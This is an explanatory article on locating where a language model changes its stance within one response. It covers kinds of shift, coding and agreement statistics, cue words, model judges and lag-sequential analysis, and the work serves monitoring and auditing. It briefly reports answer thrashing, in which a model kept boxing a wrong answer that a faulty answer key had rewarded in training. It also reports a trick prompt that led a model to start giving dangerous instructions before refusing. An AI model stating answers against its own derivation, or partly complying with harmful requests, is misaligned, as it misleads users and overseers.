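# Detecting where a model changes its stance within one response

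## What a change of stance within one response is

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When given a question, it usually takes a position somewhere in its response, such as naming an answer, endorsing a claim, or agreeing to a request. The *stance* at a given point is that position and how firmly the response states it. A *stance shift* is a change in the position or its firmness between two points of one response, with no new user message in between. Locating the shift means finding its *onset*, the first token or sentence of the new stance.

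Anthropic described an extreme case in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the safety and capability document that accompanies a release). The model was calculating the area of a triangle and derived −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but it wrote 48. It multiplied again, got 24, confirmed 24, and gave 48 as its final answer. It then wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later attributed the error to a demon. After switching several more times, it derived 24 again without a mistake and put 48 in the answer box. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". Its staff saw it during training, often on problems where a faulty answer key had rewarded the wrong number, and they do not expect it to occur appreciably often elsewhere. Ordinary shifts are less conspicuous, such as an "actually" in the fourth paragraph of an explanation or a "however, I can't" after two steps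 of instructions.

### How a response comes to change course

A model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it processes the prompt and the text so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

That draw can matter a great deal. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story in which one different word determines whether Billy wakes up in a hotel or a spaceship. In its factual example, a model answering a question about the British head of state might first write that the current year is 2021, which leads to Queen Elizabeth, or 2024, which leads to King Charles. Once written, the year is part of the input to every later step, just as the user's question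 is, so the name is almost determined by the time the model reaches it.

The model cannot go back and change the year, either, because earlier tokens are fixed once generated. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) notes this when contrasting ordinary models with a diffusion model, which fills in a whole stretch of text over several passes and can overwrite an early answer after working out the reasoning below it. An ordinary model has to write its correction after the error, and both stay in the response. This is inconvenient for the reader, but it lets an analyst see the old stance and the new one in the order the model produced them.

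A model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a rhyme before starting the line that ends with it. The same work describes a trick prompt that got the model to start giving dangerous instructions. The model refused only after finishing the sentence it was writing, and the researchers traced part of the delay to internal features that favour grammatical, self-consistent continuations. This is one case study on one model, but it gives some reason to expect changes of stance at sentence boundaries.

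Many current models write a long *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it token by token, like the rest of their output, between special markers that separate it from the final response. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) explains how this affects refusals. A model without a trace has to settle whether to refuse before its first visible word, at least if it is to refuse cleanly. With a trace, the refusal can form between the prompt and the trace, at any sentence within the trace, or between the trace and the answer. The same is true of any other stance. However, outsiders often cannot read the trace. According to the vendor documentation that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed in May 2026, OpenAI returned summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning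 by default. A summary may well obscure the hesitations an analyst is looking for.

A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for that token. These vectors are called *activations*. The three models in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) have 32 layers each, so a response of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 vectors. The text contains only the sampled tokens, but the vectors can also carry information about what comes later in the response. Reading them requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means working at the developer or running a model whose weights are public.

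### Four kinds of shift

Linguists have long treated a speaker's certainty as part of stance. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) reproduces a 1999 definition by Biber and colleagues, which describes epistemic markers as words that convey how certain and reliable the speaker judges a proposition to be. So a response can change its stance by expressing more or less certainty about the same answer.

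The kinds are easiest to tell apart on a single question. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked to "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and answers "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. The continuations below are invented, and the last row needs a different request.

| Kind | What happens to the position | How the response might go on |
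|---|---|---|
| Hedging | It stays, less firmly | "She was probably born there, though I may be thinking of her Senate seat." |
| Retraction | The response withdraws it | "That is wrong. Clinton was not born in New York City." |
| Reversal | Another position replaces it | "Actually, Clinton was born in Chicago. Theodore Roosevelt fits." |
| Refusal partway | The response stops supplying what it had begun to supply | Two steps of a procedure, then "I can't help with the rest." |

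Hedging is most obvious in word choice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "seem" as hedges, and "clearly" or "definitely" as their opposites. A response with "might" in every sentence keeps the same cautious stance throughout. Hedging marks a shift only when it increases or decreases between two points in the response, as in a move from "possibly" to "certainly".

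Retraction and reversal are often given the same name. Yang and Jia define retraction as the model's immediate acknowledgement that its own answer is wrong or falls short of the request, whether or not a better answer follows. *Features as Rewards* (2026) separates these cases with an automated judge, which labels a continuation as *maintaining* a claim (including by adding detail to it), *retracting* it without a specific replacement, or *correcting* it with one. This distinction is useful because an experimenter studying a reversal can look for when the model began to favour the new answer, whereas there may be no new answer after a bare retraction.

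For refusals, the difficulty is deciding whether the model had started to comply first. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts a response as having started to comply only if some of the requested content comes before the refusal, such as items of a list or part of a story, so "Sure, I can help" does not count. This rule is right for measuring what content the model provided, but it is too strict for tracking stance, because "Sure" followed by "I can't" is a change of position even if the model provided no content in between.

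Contradiction looks similar to a change of stance but needs different treatment. If a derivation obtains x = 3, checks it, and then gives x = 5 as the answer, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) classes this as a contradiction because the response withdraws neither claim. After a retraction, at most one of the claims still stands. The triangle transcript contains open reversals in the middle and a contradiction in its last two lines, which derive 24 and then box 48.

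Another related phenomenon is a change of answer between turns. *Certainty robustness* (2026) has a user reply "You are wrong!" and records whether the model changes its answer. The cause of any change is then external, and its position is known. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise distinguishes correction after a follow-up prompt from correction in mid-generation, where the model continues directly from an error. The researchers plant the error in that paper's experiments, but in ordinary use a detector has to find both the error and the point where the model turns away from it.

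### Events and phases

In *Observational Study of Behavior*, a guide to recording what animals do, Altmann (1974) separates *events*, which are instantaneous, from *states*, which last. For example, sitting down is an event and being seated is a state. Every act takes some time, so observers choose how to record it according to their question. They record events to find out how often something happens, and states to find out how much time it fills. Altmann also notes that if the states are mutually exclusive and together cover everything, recording the time of each transition preserves their frequencies, order and durations.

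Text can also be divided into events and states, measured in tokens or sentences instead of minutes. "Wait, that's not right" is an event, and a stretch over which the response holds one answer is a state, or *phase*. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) divides each response this way, into an off-topic region, a correction region that opens with a phrase like "Wait, that's not right", and an on-topic region.

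A marker word often appears without a new phase. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) points out that people use "wait" to pause or reflect as well as to make a correction. Models also differ widely in how often they write it. The word appeared in over 95% of the reasoning traces from that paper's Qwen models and in 2.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the Qwen models probably don't change their stance thirty-five times as often. A sentence with such a marker is an *inflection point*, a place where the text signals a change of course, whether or not a new phase follows.

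One remedy is to require each phase to last a minimum length. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. It counts a reversal only if one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps, a different answer later leads for at least three, and the response ends on that different answer. Applied to sentences, this rule would ignore the line of the triangle transcript that goes from 48 to 24 and back to 48 within four very short sentences. That is acceptable when only the final answer matters, but not when the rapid switching is itself the subject of study.

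### The stance in the text and the answer the model is disposed to give

A shift in the text need not coincide with a shift in the model. At any token, each possible answer has some probability of being the one the model would give if left to finish. These probabilities are the model's *disposition*. They depend on the model and the text so far, but the visible words need not reflect them. In the triangle case, Anthropic's researchers found an internal feature promoting "48" that was active while the model was processing the problem statement, before it had calculated anything.

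Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* gives one example of each sort. On a history question, a small classifier reading the activations predicted the correct answer with high confidence before the prompt had ended, yet the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and worked through every option several times. On a question about Python syntax, the classifier at first predicted option B. At step 38 the trace reached a point about Python 3, and both the text and the classifier's prediction moved to C, so only the Python trace contains a change of mind in any strong sense.

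Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure this distinction for questions with a fixed set of answers. *Answer onset* is the first token at which a parser can read the answer from the text. *Commitment time* is the first earlier position at which the model's probabilities favour the eventual answer by a set margin and do not switch away again before answer onset. The *lead* is the number of tokens between the two. If answer onset is at token 50 and commitment time is at token 30, the lead is 20 tokens. Commitment time can only be identified in retrospect, since nobody can know at token 30 that the probabilities won't switch later.

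Zhang and colleagues say that this measures only how the model's probability divides among specified answers in specified wordings, not what the model believes. Their caution is sensible, because "belief" could also refer to at least one other thing. Yang and Jia ask a model separately where Clinton was born, and distinguish that stored knowledge from what they call the model's momentary belief while it is writing the answer. A model that can give the right birthplace in a fresh conversation can still be disposed, midway through the current one, to stand by a wrong answer.

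Chance in sampling can also reverse the stance in the text. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, note that a model might seemingly "change its mind" at each sampled token, and they call a model committed once alternative outcomes are no longer really open to it. Suppose the probabilities stand at 55 to 45 between two answers. The text may state the first and then, after an unlucky draw, argue for the second, even though the model was close to undecided all along and its disposition had hardly moved before the draw.

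### What the location is good for

A change of stance in the text may not coincide with a change in the model's disposition, and much of the interest comes from this gap. A reader who sees "Wait, I made a mistake" in a trace would like to know whether the model's answer changed at that sentence, had changed long before, or never changed. Answering this requires locating any change in both the text and the model's disposition, which a verdict on the whole response doesn't do.

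Another use is intervention. De Negri and colleagues distinguish a monitor that classifies the finished response, one that detects a failure already under way, and one that warns before the failure begins. Only the last leaves time to stop the model, steer it, or resample from an earlier point before any of the failure is written. Their case study covers responses that fall into endless repetition, but the protocol is meant for any failure with an identifiable first token, which includes a response that turns harmful halfway. Unlike repetition loops, many stance shifts are improvements, and when a model corrects itself, the part to discard is the text before the shift.

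Detecting changes of stance also helps with auditing. A reviewer with thousands of long responses cannot read them all closely, and a single label per response leaves out too much. For example, a response that lists half of a dangerous procedure and then declines counts as a refusal if judged by its last line. If the reviewer knows where the stance changed, they can see how much of the procedure the response had already given.

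Evidence for a shift can come from the text, after people or another model divide it into units, usually sentences, and give each a code such as *assert*, *hedge* or *reverse*. Experimenters can also cut the response off and either tell the model to answer at once or have it write many new endings and count how many reach each answer. Or they can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the upcoming answer from the model's activations.

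Researchers who study human interaction have worked with records like this for decades, and three of their methods can be used here. Lag-sequential analysis tests whether one code follows another more often than expected by chance, so it needs labelled text. A hidden Markov model treats the record as the noisy output of a few unobserved phases and infers which phase produced each stretch. It can use either codes or numbers. Change-point detection searches a series for the position where its statistical behaviour changes, and is better suited to numbers, such as the probability of an answer at each token.

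## Dividing a response into units and labelling their stance

An analyst divides a response into units, writes the codes, applies them, marks where each phase begins, and checks that a second annotator would have done much the same. Bakeman and Quera's (2011) handbook covers these steps for observing people and animals, including how to devise a coding scheme and train observers.

The table below shows an invented response to a question about the capital of Australia. The last column gives the probability that an imaginary probe assigns to "Sydney" after each sentence.

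| | Sentence | Code | Probe: "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Australia is Sydney. | assert | 0.92 |
| 2 | It is the largest city. | assert | 0.88 |
| 3 | I may be confusing size with status. | hedge | 0.70 |
| 4 | Parliament may sit elsewhere. | hedge | 0.35 |
| 5 | No, the capital is Canberra. | reverse | 0.12 |
| 6 | Canberra was chosen in 1908. | assert | 0.05 |

### Choosing the unit

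A token is too small to label for stance. The "may" in sentence 3 is part of a hedge, but an annotator can only tell that from the words around it. A paragraph is too large for this example, which is a single paragraph, because one label would not show the change.

In long reasoning traces too, a paragraph can easily contain both an error and its correction. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built a labelling scheme for such traces and counted local verifications, in which a model suspects an error partway through and corrects it within a few steps. They found 19.1 of these per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a finished answer. Yet four of the six schemes they compare label whole paragraphs.

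The sentence is the usual compromise on unit size. ReasoningFlow starts from sentences and splits one only when its clauses serve different functions. In "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", the first clause is a calculation and the second is a plan to check it. The same rule makes sense for stance. "The capital is Sydney, though I'm not sure" would be split at "though" into an assertion and a hedge.

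Another option is to divide the response at each intermediate answer. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficity* (2025) defines a "thinking chunk" as a stretch of reasoning together with the intermediate answer it leads to. Comparing neighbouring chunks makes changes of answer easy to find, but misses any hedging inside a chunk.

*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) places span boundaries automatically, using the first three words of each sentence. A sentence starts a new span if its opening occurs in at least 100 traces and at least three datasets, and all three words are among the 2,000 most common in the collection. Otherwise it joins the span before it. From 44,662 traces, this procedure kept 5,464 openings, such as "let me check" and "wait let me".

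The filters exclude subject matter so that "the double bond" in a chemistry trace doesn't count as a signal. This makes reversals harder to locate. "No, the capital" is unlikely to open sentences in 100 traces from three datasets, so the program would probably attach sentence 5 to the span before it, leaving the reversal without its own unit.

### Writing the codes

Codes should be *mutually exclusive* (no unit fits two) and *exhaustive* (every unit fits one). The example needs only three codes, but a set for general use might have a code for each kind of shift (*hedge*, *retract*, *reverse* and *refuse*), plus *assert* for a unit that states or supports a position without qualification and *other* for anything else, such as "Let me think about this".

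Even these codes overlap. "No, it's probably Canberra" both reverses and hedges, so the instructions have to state which code to use. *Reverse* is the sensible choice if the aim is to locate changes, since the hedge applies only to the new answer.

The codes also don't record which position a sentence supports. Sentences 1 and 6 are both coded *assert*, although sentence 1 supports Sydney and sentence 6 supports Canberra. Annotators should therefore record the position in a separate column, which here would be "Sydney" for the first four sentences and "Canberra" for the last two.

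Published schemes for reasoning traces mostly label what a step does, which is related to its stance but not the same. Lee and colleagues' ReasoningFlow has eight such labels: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. A reflection may affirm or reject an earlier step, so ReasoningFlow also labels the links between steps, using fourteen types. A *negative* link runs from a step to a later reflection that denies it or casts doubt on it, and an *attack* link runs from a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. In the example, an attack link would run from sentence 1 to sentence 5.

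Links are better than codes for marking reversals, because a reversal only makes sense relative to an earlier claim, and a link records which one. Labelling links also takes much more work. In the ReasoningFlow agreement check, 1,657 steps produced 122,630 pairs to judge.

Codes can also come from the data. For ReasonOps, Lee, Queen and Zou converted each three-word opening into a vector representing its meaning, grouped the vectors into seven clusters, and had a model name the clusters. The two closest to a change of stance are *qualifying* ("but the problem") and *backtracking* ("wait no"). *TRACES* (2026) describes a looser procedure, in which a model suggested labels for the steps of a trace and the researchers merged labels with a common meaning. This is a good way to discover what models often do, but one frequent label was "verification", which can leave the answer unchanged.

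### Marking the onset

Once the units have codes and positions, a rule can determine the onsets. A new phase begins at each unit whose position or firmness differs from the previous unit's. The example has two onsets: sentence 3, where the firmness drops, and sentence 5, where the position changes. Sentence 6 has a different code from sentence 5 but doesn't begin a phase, because it holds the same position just as firmly.

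An analyst interested only in changes of answer would keep sentence 5 and ignore sentence 3. This choice moves the first onset by two sentences, so analysts have to write it into the instructions before anyone starts labelling.

Comparing stance changes with signals recorded at every token also requires an onset token for each change. The simplest convention is to use the first token of the unit, which is "No" in sentence 5. Another is to use the token where the new answer appears, which is "Canberra", four words later. In a long sentence, the two could be dozens of tokens apart. Either convention works if the analyst applies it consistently.

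### Measuring agreement

Two annotators will agree on some units by luck, especially if one code is very common. Cohen's kappa, which dates from a 1960 paper by Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of units on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree if they assigned codes at random, each using their own overall code frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

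Suppose annotator A gives the codes in the table. Annotator B agrees except on sentence 4, which B codes as *other* because it concerns Parliament and not the capital.

- They agree on five sentences of six, so p_o = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.
- A uses *assert* three times, *hedge* twice and *reverse* once. B uses *assert* three times and *hedge*, *reverse* and *other* once each.
- Chance agreement is p_e = (3/6 × 3/6) + (2/6 × 1/6) + (1/6 × 1/6) + (0 × 1/6) = 12/36 ≈ 0.33.
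- So κ = (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.75.

Six sentences are far too few for a stable figure. If B also coded sentence 3 as *other*, kappa would fall to 0.54.

Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one outcome is much more common than the other. *Suckling and allosuckling behavior of dairy calves in indoor dam-rearing systems* reports that three observers agreed on 85% of the events lasting at least 16 seconds, but kappa was only 0.21, which it attributes partly to the uneven distribution of outcomes. Reversals are rare in most responses, so kappa is likely to be low for them too, even if raw agreement is high.

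It therefore helps to report agreement for each code separately and to sample enough examples of the rare codes. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) sampled in this way to validate its labels for reasoning operations, drawing up to 12 spans per label, 84 in total.

Annotators can agree on most of the labels and still disagree on the onset, which is what a detector has to find. Suppose a response of 100 sentences changes its answer once, and one annotator places the change at sentence 50 while the other places it at sentence 53. They record the same position for 97 sentences, so kappa for the position column is 0.94. Kappa is high despite the disagreement because the 97 sentences outside the disputed span are easy to label and dominate the score.

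This also happens with real observers. In *The preschool classroom linguistic environment*, agreement on how long each kind of interaction lasted was above 0.97 (1 is perfect). When the researchers matched up individual events, the average kappa was 0.66 for interaction with adults and 0.53 with peers. They explain that this kind of kappa tends to be lower because it also counts events that one observer recorded and the other missed as disagreements.

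*STEADY* (2025), a toolbox for behavioural data, separately evaluates whether annotators identify the same events and whether they assign them the same categories. For stance shifts, an analyst could pair the two annotators' onsets that lie within, say, two sentences of each other. The analyst could then report the share of onsets left unpaired, the typical distance between paired onsets, and kappa for the codes of the matched pairs.

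This distinction affects how to read the agreement figures for ReasoningFlow. Lee and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, and report high agreement on both the step labels (0.885) and the links (0.919). But one of the researchers had divided the traces beforehand, and everyone labelled the same units, so the figures don't measure agreement on the boundaries.

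### Cue words

The simplest way to find shifts is to search for words such as "wait", "actually" or "however". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested how reliable "wait" is as a signal. They took the opening steps of correct solutions to mathematics problems, made a copy of each with one arithmetic error, and had a model continue both. The model was a version of OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. It wrote "wait" within the next two sentences for 73.7% of the openings with an error and 25.4% of those without.

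So "wait" does carry information, but correct steps are usually much more common than faulty ones. If one step in twenty contained an error, then at these rates only about 13% of the steps followed by a "wait" would be faulty:

(0.05 × 0.737) / (0.05 × 0.737 + 0.95 × 0.254) ≈ 0.13

Some of the remaining occurrences are pure habit. One solution from the trained model contains the word 36 times, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

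The figures also depend on the model. Before the reinforcement learning, the same OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of those without. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens while solving 91.4% of a set of mathematics problems. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B also rarely writes it, and often opens sentences with "but" or "perhaps". Kou and colleagues recommend measuring how informative a marker is on the version of the model under study, which their test can do from sampled text alone.

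Searching for "wait" can also pick up checks that change nothing. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer. In traces that reached that answer, the probability usually made one sudden jump. A "wait" before the jump tended to reconsider or extend the reasoning, whereas a "wait" after it typically re-checked a settled answer, as in "Wait, but let me double-check".

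ReasonOps has the same problem because its labels depend on how a span opens. In Lee, Queen and Zou's worked example, one *backtracking* span starts with "Wait, but let me double-check my calculations", and the check ends in "Correct." They also had a model judge classify 1,294 backtracking spans from science questions. It classed 85.4% as re-checking a single calculation or claim, 12.8% as reopening part of the problem, and 1.6% as abandoning the approach. This shows that backtracking rarely changes the method, but it doesn't measure how often backtracking changes the answer, which correcting a single number could do.

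Cue words also miss changes of stance that a response doesn't announce. If sentence 5 of the example were "The capital is Canberra", there would be no cue to find. In experiments with planted errors, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the final answer was sometimes right even though the trace never corrected the error. This happened in 20.1% of samples on one set of problems and 10.8% on another. The researchers suspect a hidden self-correction, but they also consider that the model may have memorized the answer, or ignored the trace and solved the problem again.

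Other experiments with planted errors also found unannounced corrections. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* separates open self-correction from "silent bypass", in which the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found corrections ranging from implicit to explicit in models without special training for reasoning. However, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), whose tasks included small Sudoku puzzles, never observed a correction without a written acknowledgement of the error first. The frequency of unannounced corrections could be quite different in ordinary responses, where nobody has planted an error.

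They are also harder to code. A response that states a second answer without withdrawing the first may have changed its stance or may just contradict itself. One practical rule is to count a reversal if the rest of the response builds on the new answer. In the altered example, sentence 6 would determine whether to count one.

### Hedge lexicons

A hedge lexicon is a list of words that express uncertainty. The one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* contains "might", "perhaps", "may", "could" and "unclear". It matches whole words, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may". A match doesn't count if one of the three preceding tokens is a negation such as "not" or "no".

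On the six sentences, this lexicon would pick out 3 and 4, as the table does, but it would do worse on small variations. In "No, it may be Canberra", the negation rule would discard the hedge "may" because it is close to the "No" that marks the reversal. The rule is reasonable for phrases like "not likely", but it misfires on corrections, which often begin with "no".

A more general problem is that the lexicon counts hedges about side issues. If sentence 6 were "Canberra was probably chosen in 1908", the doubt would be about the date, and the answer would be as firm as before. Researchers on hedge detection call the words that a hedge applies to its *scope*. The CoNLL-2010 shared task, which *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (2025) cites, was to detect both hedges and their scope.

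Scope doesn't settle every case. In sentence 4, "may" applies to where Parliament sits. An annotator will see this as doubt about Sydney only if they know that the seat of parliament is usually the capital. Annotator B in the kappa example did not make that connection.

A fixed list also misses unusual phrasing. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompts a model to extract the hedging phrase from a sentence, with examples such as "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind", which few lexicons would contain.

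To measure firmness, an analyst needs to know how strong a phrase is, as well as which phrase was used. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) had a model read hedged statements and estimate, from 0 to 100, how probable the speaker considered each one. "Almost certain" scored high and "highly unlikely" scored low. A score for every sentence would be a convenient input for change-point detection, but it mixes position with firmness. "It is highly unlikely that Sydney is the capital" gets a low score even though it is a firm stance against Sydney.

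According to the literature review in *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), hedge words are precise markers of uncertainty, but detecting them depends heavily on the domain, and existing work doesn't separate performed hesitancy from genuine hesitancy. A stance annotator can code both as *hedge*, since the code describes the text. Judging whether the model was really undecided requires the signals that record its disposition.

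### Model judges

A model judge is a language model instructed to assign the codes. It reads each unit in context, so it can in principle recognize an unannounced reversal or ignore a hedge about a date. For ReasoningFlow, Lee and colleagues compared several models' labels with their own manual labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels. The best score for labelling steps was 0.865, from Gemini-3.1-Flash. The best score for labelling links, which include the *attack* links that mark corrections, was only 0.646, from Gemini-3-Pro.

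They then edited 30 of the automatic annotations by hand and scored the originals against the edited versions, getting 0.909 for steps and 0.869 for links. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because the traces were different, and some of the improvement may come from editors leaving plausible labels alone. Labels that people produce without seeing the model's suggestions are a stricter test.

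Three judges assigned ReasonOps labels to held-out spans with 70% to 76% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. The best kappa was 0.693, but this is somewhat inflated because Lee, Queen and Zou tried six cluster counts and chose seven clusters, which gave the highest kappa. The judges also received a list of typical openings for each label, so they could have done fairly well by matching those without considering what the span did.

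A model judge can have a fairly high kappa and still get the direction of a change wrong. Kou and colleagues had a panel of ten annotators agree on which of 60 sentences were revisions, using text from an OLMo-3 model before and after reinforcement learning. By the panel's labels, the rate of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge agreed with the panel at a kappa of 0.64, but its labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9% because it marked far too many revisions in the earlier text. A second judge, with a kappa of 0.71, showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%. It would be hard to predict from such similar kappas that one judge would get the direction wrong, so analysts comparing two models should check the judge against human labels on text from each.

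Judges usually receive the whole response, and the ending can affect how they label the middle. For example, "I may be confusing size with status" is a hedge when read without the ending, but a judge that has already read "No, the capital is Canberra" might label it as the start of the reversal, moving the onset from sentence 5 to sentence 3.

People make a similar mistake when they learn an outcome and then overstate how probable it had seemed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes this hindsight bias in its review of earlier work and cites a study of clinical timelines in which language models' judgments shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a related bias, "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores faulty steps and assesses only whether the final result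 is correct. The ReasonOps judge that classified most backtracks as local was given the full trace, so either bias could have affected its figures.

The obvious remedy is to give the judge only the text up to and including the unit it is labelling. Similarly, when a judge in ReasoningFlow checks whether a step is logically correct, it receives only the earlier steps linked to that step, though the purpose is to shorten the input. Labelling each unit twice, with and without the text that follows it, would show how much that text affects the label.

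Labels made without seeing the ending are the fairer target for a detector that runs while the model is writing, since the detector can't see the ending either. They don't work well for unannounced reversals, however, because the judge can't yet tell whether the response will build on the new answer. An annotator with the full text can read sentence 6 and then mark sentence 5 as the onset. A live detector can do the same, but only after the model has written sentence 6.

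## Testing which moves follow which with lag-sequential analysis

In the Sydney example, two hedges come just before the reversal. A hedge may signal that a model is about to change its answer, but a model that hedges all the time will also hedge before some of its reversals by chance. Lag-sequential analysis tests whether one code follows another more often, or less often, than would be expected from their frequencies alone.

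### Origins

Psychologists developed lag-sequential analysis in the 1970s for coded observations of people and animals. Sackett proposed it, and Gottman applied it to married couples. The University of Oregon's *Lecture Plan* reproduces data that Gottman reported in 1980, in which wives' tendency to be negative just after their husbands were negative correlated at 0.39 between two discussions. This suggests a lasting habit, though not a very strong one.

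Averages would hide such patterns. *Capturing the Temporal Sequence of Interaction in Young Siblings* points out that a child who starts calmly and grows steadily more aggressive can have the same average as one who is moderately aggressive throughout. Likewise, a response that starts certain and ends doubtful can contain as many hedges as one that is mildly doubtful throughout.

Sequential analysis can also show which behaviour accounts for a change in an average. Walker (2016), in *So much data, so little time*, filmed 23 infants playing with their caregivers in three sessions over a month. On average, caregivers became more responsive to some infant behaviours. Sequential analysis traced this to caregivers using their voices more to engage the infant after every kind of infant behaviour.

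Allison and Liker (1982) showed that Sackett's original statistic, which Gottman had adopted, was incorrect. Researchers now use a corrected version, and Bakeman and Quera, in addition to their handbook, wrote software for it. The method has spread to psychotherapy, education and sport, according to *A Psychoanalytical Perspective on the Co-therapeutic Relationship With a Group of Siblings*. *Indirect Observation in Everyday Contexts* describes its use on coded text, which is the closest precedent for using it on model responses.

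### How the test works

The analyst first chooses a *lag*, k, and pairs each unit with the one k places after it. At lag 1, the six sentences give five pairs, or *transitions*: assert to assert, assert to hedge, hedge to hedge, hedge to reverse, and reverse to assert. Lag 2 gives four pairs, one of which links the hedge in sentence 3 to the reversal in sentence 5. Both units in a pair always come from the same response.

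The analyst then adds up the transitions from many responses. In this invented table, the responses contain 1,000 transitions at lag 1, and "other" stands for all the remaining codes.

| First code | Followed by reverse | Followed by other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Other | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Bakeman and Gottman (2009), in *Issues in sequential analysis*, explain that classical statistics assumes independent observations, whereas sequential analysis tries to detect dependence. It does so by comparing the observed counts with the counts to expect if the observations were independent. The expected count for a cell is

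E = R × C / N

where R is the total for its row, C is the total for its column, and N is the number of transitions. The *adjusted residual* measures how far the observed count O is from E:

z = (O − E) / √(E(1 − R/N)(1 − C/N))

If the first code has no bearing on the second and the counts are large enough, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. For hedge to reverse, the calculation goes as follows:

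- E = 200 × 80 / 1,000 = 16, so there are 24 more of these transitions than expected.
- The denominator is √(16 × 0.80 × 0.92) ≈ 3.43.
- So z = 24 / 3.43 ≈ 7.0.

The factor (1 − R/N) corrects Sackett's formula. Without it, z would be about 6.3, which wouldn't change the conclusion here but could if z were closer to the significance threshold.

A large z means that the evidence for a pattern is clear, but the pattern itself may be weak, because z grows with the amount of data. Ten times as many transitions in the same proportions would give a z of 22. For the strength of the pattern, analysts often report Yule's Q, which, as Saqr and López-Pernas explain in *Lag transition networks*, stays on a scale from −1 to 1 whatever the sample size. It multiplies the two diagonals of the table and compares the products:

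Q = (40 × 760 − 160 × 40) / (40 × 760 + 160 × 40) ≈ 0.65

Percentages are easier to interpret. A reversal immediately follows 20% of hedges and 5% of other sentences. This is a strong association, but hedges would still predict reversals poorly, because 80% of hedges aren't immediately followed by a reversal and half of reversals don't come immediately after a hedge.

### Why one response is not enough

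The six-sentence response has five transitions. Two of them start from a hedge and one ends in a reversal, so the expected count from hedge to reverse is 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4. The observed count is 1. The count could only have been 0 or 1, so an expected count of 0.4 means the pattern had a 40% chance of appearing even if hedges and reversals were unrelated.

*A Mixed Methods Framework for Psychoanalytic Group Therapy* gives 30 coded items as the minimum for valid results, which is far too few for rare codes. A common rule of thumb for such tests is an expected count of at least 5. Reaching that at the rates in the pooled table takes about 313 transitions, or 63 responses of six sentences.

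Pooling responses provides enough data for a test, but the result describes the model's tendencies across those responses and doesn't locate the shift in any of them. In the Sydney response, the annotator located the reversal by coding sentence 5 as *reverse*, and a z of 7 from other responses doesn't confirm or change that coding. The test can show whether a hedge deserves attention as a possible precursor to a reversal.

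Models do seem to have habits of this kind. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often models working as agents moved between activities such as planning and reasoning. The transition measures that passed its three tests were highly consistent between two halves of the data from one task (reliability 0.93 to 0.98), but much less consistent between tasks (0.50 to 0.65). A table built from mathematics problems may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves when it refuses a request.

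### When the transitions change partway through

A pooled table assumes *stationarity*, meaning the transition probabilities are the same throughout a response. This is doubtful for stance, because a reversal can occur only after a position has been stated.

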